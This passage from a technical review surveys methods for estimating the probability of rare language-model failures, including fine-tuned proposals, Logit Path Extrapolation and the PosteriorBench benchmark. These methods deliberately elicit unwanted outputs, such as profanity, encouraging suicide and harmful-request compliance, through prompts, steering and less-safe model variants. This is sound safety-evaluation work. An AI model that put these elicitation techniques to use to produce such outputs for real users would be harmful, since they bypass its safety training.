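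Yang and colleagues therefore use the KL divergence as the penalty instead of χ². The failures that the proposal produces most often contribute most to the KL divergence, so even a batch that misses one side gives an accurate estimate of it. In their experiments, the weights also varied much less with this penalty than with one based on χ².

However, the divergence in the last column hardly distinguishes poor coverage from terrible coverage. Between the third and fifth rows, the true ESS falls by a factor of 10,000 while the divergence rises only from 0.64 to 0.69. The penalty discourages the copy from starting to favour one side, but does little to correct a copy that already does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty cannot recover failures that the surrogate systematically neglects.

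### Tests down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were single tokens, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. The reference values were calculated from next-token probabilities, as in the earlier test of score-biased sampling. For the rarest tokens in two of the settings, these values had relative errors of 0.7% and 1.3%.

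They measure accuracy in orders of magnitude, as the error that 95% of estimates stay within. Mean squared error is more common, but it can favor underestimates, because an estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has one of 9,801.

The table gives the number of draws needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. Each row is an average over ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The last column includes training time, and its value for Gemma-2 is calculated from the reported figures.

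| Model and response length | Draws, Iterative Unalignment | Draws, brute force | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750-fold |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660-fold |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949-fold |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million | about 2,400-fold |

For 50-token responses, this cuts the time on one GPU from 25 days to about 37 minutes. On GPT-2 Small, the average saving for these tokens was more than 800-fold at every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted.

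The estimates are still rough. With 128 draws after training, the average 95% error for GPT-2 tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ was about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of more than about 15. If a developer expects a billion runs, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ predicts ten failures, but the true number could be 150. The errors on Gemma-2 were generally larger.

These errors are much larger than the ESS would suggest. In the training run that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the ESS of the failing responses reached its 10% target, which corresponds to χ² = 9. With that value, the formula gives a relative error of about 50% for 128 draws from a copy that fails 30% of the time. The larger errors in the tests suggest that the ESS often did not reflect part of the event.

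Changing the model's weights gave smaller errors than adding a single trained vector to the activations or the logits. A version of twisted SMC guided by a similar surrogate averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of brute force on ten rare tokens, because repeated resampling left too few distinct prefixes.

### Several routes to the same failure

Single tokens are an unusually favourable case, because the altered copy directly raises the probability of the event. Researchers also don't need the method for them, since the reference calculation is more precise and covers the whole vocabulary. Combinations of tokens are a harder test. The event that "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order has a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. The method needed 2,090 times fewer draws than brute force to estimate this to within a factor of ten. If the tokens can appear in any order, the copy has to cover six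 orders instead of one. The probability is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the reduction in draws falls to 196-fold.

With training included, the savings in compute were 35-fold and 11-fold. Brute force used less compute for all six tested combinations with probabilities of 8 × 10⁻⁵ or more.

Real failures may be even harder. An agent can delete a database in many ways, the surrogate may be only loosely related to the outcome, and there is no precise reference for checking what the copy has missed.

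### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate a target model's failure rate without importance weights. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of models between the target model and a less safe variant, measures how often these intermediate models fail, and extends the trend to the target model. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from small numbers of queries to larger ones.

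For each token, the method takes a weighted average of the two models' logits. In terms of probabilities,

q_α(token) ∝ p(token)^α × u(token)^(1−α)

where p is the target model, u is the less safe variant, and α runs from 0 for the variant to 1 for the target. This is an annealing path between the two models, applied one token at a time. An annealed sampler would carry weighted particles along the path, whereas Pernice and Aranguri sample separately at each point and count failures.

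They found that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. To see why, suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses. The variant is equally likely to refuse or comply, while the target complies once in a million attempts. The odds of compliance are then about 10^(−6α). They are 1 in 1,000 halfway along the path, and each further step of 0.1 in α divides them by about four.

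The method first tries different values of α, sampling ten responses at each, until it finds one at which at least half of the responses fail. It then moves α towards the target in steps, sampling up to 100 responses at each value, and stops when none fail. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured failure rates.

Even if the trend is perfectly straight, the extrapolation magnifies random errors. If the true rates are 32%, 10% and 3.2% at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the line gives a rate of 0.1% for the target model. But with 100 responses at each point, the extrapolated rate would typically be wrong by a factor of nearly four, mostly because only about three of the responses at α = 0.7 would be failures.

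### What the 30-fold saving measures

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. They divided these requests into those it answered at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never answered. Logit Path Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as brute-force sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses.

This figure measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their failure rates. It would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high, so it can't be compared directly with the 10- to 20-fold saving from steered proposals.

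Logit Path Extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling in this test. But the importance sampler drew responses directly from the less safe variant, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to reduce variance.

The method has a practical advantage for long tasks. It requires only a record of whether each run failed, so the weights cannot degenerate as conversations grow longer. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole evaluation pipelines, such as an automated red team that talks to the model over several turns.

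Goodfire's *model diff amplification* uses a related formula to find rare failures instead of estimating their rates. It exaggerates the change that further training made to a model's logits, so that side effects of the training appear more often.

### Failures that the altered model does not share

The straight line can be badly wrong if the two models fail in different ways. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that insults its users. The target model outputs "numbskull" once in a million responses and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe variant often outputs "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". The trend along the path follows the rate of "numbskull", so the line predicts a total of one in a million, when the true total is 11 times that.

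Importance sampling from the variant would usually give the same wrong answer, because most runs would contain no "buffoon" and the other weights would look normal. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds a similar problem in forecasts that extrapolate from a small evaluation set to deployment. These forecasts usually predict too many failures, but can predict too few when the evaluation set misses a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate.

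Measuring more points on the path would eventually reveal the second insult, because the curve would flatten near the target model. But if the rate of "numbskull" falls as 10^(−6α), it stays above one in 100,000 until α reaches 0.83. The curve would flatten only beyond that point, where failures are so rare that detecting the change would take about as many responses as brute force.

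## PosteriorBench and the distance from the true distribution of failures

An altered copy of a model can fail often and still miss most of the ways the original fails. Checking this directly means comparing the copy's failures with a large sample of the original's, which seldom exists because the failures are rare. Xun and colleagues produced such samples by brute force, using a small model and failures that a simple text search can recognise. Their benchmark, PosteriorBench, measures how far the distribution of a method's failures is from the event posterior and how much computation the method needs.

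### One billion labelled responses

The target model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 0.8 billion parameters. Xun and colleagues took 20 short messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and sampled 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens to each. They then searched the billion responses for seven features that stand in for broader kinds of unwanted behaviour: a swear word, a Chinese character, an em dash, a mention of ChatGPT, a mention of goblins, a word repeated at least three times in a row, and phrases such as "it's not X, it's Y".

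Of the 140 combinations of message and feature, 108 had at least 500 hits, enough to measure their probabilities with a relative error below 5%. The benchmark's 21 tasks are the rarest, the median and the most common of these combinations for each feature. Their probabilities range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The model mentions ChatGPT in about one in 98,000 responses to a request for a wrestling story, and writes a Chinese character in 10% of its answers about the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree.

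Each method builds a sampler from the target model and a function that labels a response as a failure or not. Construction is measured by the number of inferences used, where generating or scoring one response counts as one. At least 10% of the sampler's responses must be failures (its hit rate), and a response may take at most twice as much compute as one from the original model. Without the compute limit, a brute-force sampler could match the event posterior exactly by querying the original model until it produced a failure.

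### Coverage and realism

Let π(x) again be the event posterior and g(x) the distribution of the sampler's failing responses. The benchmark reports two divergences:

forward KL = average over true failures of log(π(x)/g(x))

reverse KL = average over the sampler's failures of log(g(x)/π(x))

The forward KL is high when a sampler gives too little probability to failures that the original model produces, and the reverse KL is high when the sampler produces failures that the original model would hardly ever produce.

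A sampler that entirely misses half of the event posterior, as in the earlier example with a neglected side, has a reverse KL of just 0.7 but an infinite forward KL. Suppose instead that a sampler matches the event posterior in 1% of its failures, and the other 99% are gibberish that is 10¹⁵ times more probable under the sampler than under the event posterior. Its forward KL is only 4.6, but its reverse KL is about 34.

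If a sampler assigned zero probability to even one true failure, the forward KL would be infinite, so Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution at 50. They estimate the forward KL from 250 true failures that they withhold from the methods, and the reverse KL from up to 128 of the sampler's own failures. If a sampler's hit rate is below 10%, they score it as if it always returned one fixed failure, which gives a forward KL of 50. A sampler that only repeats the failures it has collected also scores 50, because its collection contains none of the withheld responses.

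### Fine-tuning on true failures

The methods that use the least compute require no training. They either add a system prompt that asks for the behaviour or steer the model's activations. Their divergences stop falling after about 10⁵ inferences. Steering reached the required hit rate in every run on 12 tasks and in no run on the other nine. Success depended more on the type of behaviour than on its rarity, since steering always worked for swear words and never for goblins. Prompting and steering also left high divergences on two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it.

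Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) samples from the original model and trains a copy of it on the failures. It catches up with the low-compute methods after about 10⁶ inferences and continues to improve. Xun and colleagues use three quarters of the SFT budget for sampling, so on the rarest task a million inferences yield only about eight training examples.

Earlier training methods try to avoid this cost by sampling from the copy during training, as failures become more common. They include the contrastive twist learning of Zhao and colleagues and GFlowNet fine-tuning, which trains the model to write each failure with probability proportional to its probability under the original. GDC and KL-DPG instead use importance weights to steer training towards the event posterior. These are the averages at about 500,000 inferences, with 63 runs per method:

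| Method | Runs below 10% hit rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Median hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| GFlowNet | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| Twist learning | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| GDC | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
| KL-DPG | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

None of the earlier methods beats SFT here. The same is true at larger budgets, except that GFlowNet's reverse KL is lower than SFT's by less than one standard error.

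Much of the gap comes from runs that never began to learn. On the eight rarest tasks, the original model fails less than once in 10,000 responses, so these methods find few failures to learn from. GFlowNet's ten unsuccessful runs, each with a forward KL of 50, contribute 7.9 of its average of 13.5.

Twist learning was designed for a sampler that also resamples unfinished responses, but the benchmark tests the twisted model alone. This probably matters little, because resampling made no visible difference with the twisted proposal in Zhao and colleagues' story experiment.

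### From divergences to sample sizes

The exp(KL) rule turns these numbers into sample sizes. Beh and colleagues show that the divergence from the event posterior to the whole proposal is the forward KL plus log(1/hit rate). The approximate number of draws is therefore

exp(forward KL) / hit rate

In one profanity task, the user asks what "get sandbagged" means, and the original model swears in one response in 17,800. The samplers compare as follows:

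| Sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hit rate | Failing samples needed | Total draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.1 | 4.3 | 18% | 22 | 120 |
| GFlowNet | 9.1 | 2.8 | 88% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Mixture of 16 prompts | 14.2 | 22.5 | 26% | 1.5 million | 5.6 million |
| Twist learning | 20.3 | 12.1 | 80% | 650 million | 820 million |
| Best single prompt | 25.1 | 25.2 | 28% | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
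| Steering | 50.0 | 47.3 | 20% | over 10²¹ | over 10²² |
| Brute force | 0 | 0 | 0.0056% | 1 | 17,800 |

Only SFT and GFlowNet need fewer draws than brute force. The best single prompt makes the model swear 5,000 times as often as usual but is a far worse way to estimate the probability of swearing. In the printed examples, SFT's response defines the phrase and uses the swear word in passing, as the original model's responses do. The prompted response shouts at the user, and the steered one is nonsense.

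Even though SFT needs only 120 draws, it saves no compute if the aim is only to estimate p, because building the sampler took 3.7 million inferences. The ordinary responses among them would contain about 156 failures, enough to estimate p to within about 8% without any training. The trained copy is useful mainly for producing further realistic failures with little compute.

One reason these sample sizes are rough is that the cap makes the forward KL a lower bound. Fewer than 5% of true failures reach the cap under samplers that meet the hit-rate requirement, but nearly all do under steering in this task.

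The rule also gives roughly the sample size at which estimates start to become usable, not precise. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) calculates that one part of Chatterjee and Diaconis's error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size. Reducing that part to 10% would take 10,000 × exp(KL) draws, although Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight. *Beyond exponential tilting* also gives a case in which the KL is finite but the variance of the estimate is infinite.

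The forward KL is an average, so it also doesn't show how much log(π/g) varies between failures. Suppose log(π/g) is 1 for half of the true failures and 49 for the other half, so the forward KL is 25. A few dozen failing samples would recover about half of p, but even exp(25) failing samples would almost certainly miss the rest.

Xun and colleagues checked the rule by estimating p from 960 draws with each of 4,968 samplers that met the hit-rate requirement. For the 1,394 samplers that should need fewer than 960 draws under the rule, the median estimate was about 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated p, and the error grew with the number of draws the rule required. Across all tasks, the best prompt methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90, and SFT at its largest budget by a factor of about four.

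The 10% hit-rate requirement can make a sampler worse for estimation. When Xun and colleagues lowered it to 1%, the submitted SFT checkpoint was usually an earlier one. SFT's median hit rate fell from 24% to 7.9%, but its average forward KL also fell, from 10.0 to 4.6. By the formula, a typical task would then need about 1/70 as many draws.

### Choosing a prompt

To find a good system prompt, Xun and colleagues have a language model write many candidates, sample 16 responses with each and rank the candidates by a selection signal. The obvious signal is the hit rate. The one that works best, called EB-JC, is based on the score

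log(hit rate) + average over the failures of log(p(x)/q(x))

This estimates log p minus the reverse KL. Since p is the same for every candidate, the prompt with the most realistic failures should get the highest score. EB-JC also pulls the average for a candidate with few failures towards the average for all candidates, so a few lucky responses are less likely to give a prompt the highest score. Without this adjustment, the divergences were nearly the same, but the hit rates were lower.

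One task asks for a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and a response counts as a failure if it contains an em dash. Selecting from 1,024 candidates by hit rate gave a prompt that told the model to mark its headings with em dashes. This prompt had a hit rate of 99%, a forward KL of 23.0 and a reverse KL of 32.9. Selecting by EB-JC gave a prompt that asked for em dashes within ordinary prose. Its hit rate was only 17%, but its divergences were lower, at 11.2 and 16.0. By the exp(KL) rule, estimating p with the second prompt would still take about 430,000 draws, compared with 40 for brute force.

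Xun and colleagues also tried a signal that estimates the forward KL, which seems more relevant to sample size. When they computed it from each candidate's own responses, it did about as badly as the hit rate, probably because those responses contain no examples of the failures the candidate misses.

### Mixing prompts and handing the text back

A mixture uses one of several prompts, chosen at random for each response. If 16 prompts each supply a sixteenth of the failures, the mixture gives every failure at least a sixteenth of the probability that any single prompt gives it. Its forward KL is therefore at most log 16, or 2.8, higher than the best prompt's, and it can be far lower if the prompts cover different failures. In the profanity task, mixing reduced the forward KL from 25.1 to 14.2, which cuts the number of failing samples needed by a factor of about 50,000.

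Across tasks, mixtures lowered the forward KL and left the reverse KL about the same. Using more than 16 prompts added little. Xun and colleagues weight each prompt by how probable its failures are under the original model, relative to their probability under the prompt. With equal weights, the reverse KL rose once a mixture had more than four prompts.

Composition applies the mixing and switching from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to any sampler, so that the original model finishes the response. It lowered both divergences for every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on, and samplers with high divergences generally improved the most.

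The profanity task suggests why. Once a response contains the swear word, later text can't undo the failure, so from that point the event posterior is identical to the original model. A system prompt that keeps the model swearing to the end of the response adds divergence without adding failures. But switching back to the original model too early reduces the number of failures, because that model seldom produces the swear word on its own.

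### Longer answers

Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours from WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues' catalogue, that only a language model can recognise. In the first, the model encourages the user to commit suicide, and in the second it claims to have a physical body. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The original model showed the first behaviour in about one response in 4,500 and the second in about one in 1,200. Although neither is especially rare by the benchmark's standards, every method did worse on them than on the main tasks.

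One reason is that the divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. SFT's divergence of 3.1 in the profanity task is about 0.06 per token. At the same rate, a 500-token response would have a divergence of 31, and the number of failing samples needed would rise from 22 to about 3 × 10¹³. The cap of 50 hides some of this growth, since a response would reach it after about 800 tokens.

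Handing the text back helps less when a judge reads the whole response, because a later sentence can change the verdict. For example, a response might contain a claim to have a body and then a statement that the claim was a joke.

Length does not explain everything. Even an explicit instruction to encourage suicide failed to reach the 10% hit rate in any run. SFT trained on 696 true failures for this behaviour and 2,860 for claims of a body, but it reached the 10% hit rate only late in training, after overfitting to them. With a 1% requirement, it could stop earlier, and it then had the lowest divergences of any method for claims of a body and the lowest reverse KL for encouraging suicide.

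### The exclusion of graded scores

PosteriorBench gives every method only yes-or-no labels, so it leaves out methods that need a graded score, such as Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC. It also excludes annealed methods, because a yes-or-no score has no intermediate values for tempering to use. Xun and colleagues argue that most real failures are binary. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. A graded score must also be designed carefully for each behaviour, so a test that relied on one might not predict how a method performs elsewhere.

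Some evidence supports this concern, since a score can work well for one prompt and badly for another. When Liu and colleagues guided the weighted ensemble by the toxicity score alone, it was less efficient than brute force on their story about a cabinet. On their rhinoceros prompt, the same kind of guidance gave a mean estimate within 1% of the reference value.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that the toxicity classifier Detoxify gives almost the same score, close to 1, to a wide range of toxic texts. This is harmless if the failure threshold is well below 1, because these texts are then all failures and should count equally, but the scores would give little guidance to a search for texts that score above 0.995.

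Many yes-or-no labels start out as graded scores, and keeping only the label discards information that a search could use. Angell and colleagues use a judge that rates the harmfulness of answers as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or higher as failures. For hallucination and sycophancy, their judge uses a scale from 0 to 100.

Yang and colleagues use graded surrogates to guide training without changing the verdict. In one test, a profanity classifier adds up a learned weight for each token in a response. Training cannot adjust the model through this score directly, so the surrogate replaces each token's weight with its expected value under the model's next-token probabilities. A similar surrogate would be easy to write for PosteriorBench's swear-word tasks but harder for "it's not X, it's Y".

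The benchmark also lets some methods use other forms of knowledge about the behaviour. The language model that writes candidate prompts receives the exact rule that defines a failure, and the construction cost excludes that model's work. A graded score would be another way to supply such knowledge.

Allowing graded scores would not be enough for PosteriorBench to include annealed sampling, because every sampler must also calculate its probability of writing any given response. A fine-tuned model can do this, but there is no simple formula for that probability when a population of particles has gone through many rounds of resampling and moves. Zhao and colleagues' upper and lower bounds might be a substitute, since they require exact samples of failures, which PosteriorBench has.

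The range of probabilities also favours SFT. At 10⁻⁵, collecting 300 true failures takes 30 million responses. At 10⁻⁹ it would take 300 billion, and methods such as the multilevel splitting of Parulekar and Liu are meant to avoid generating that many.

The exclusion is reasonable for comparing methods that must work on any behaviour without a custom score. But it means SFT's lead is not evidence against annealed methods, particularly for failures much rarer than 10⁻⁵. Xun and colleagues have released all one billion responses, so other researchers could add a separate comparison that allows graded scores and includes the compute needed to calculate them.
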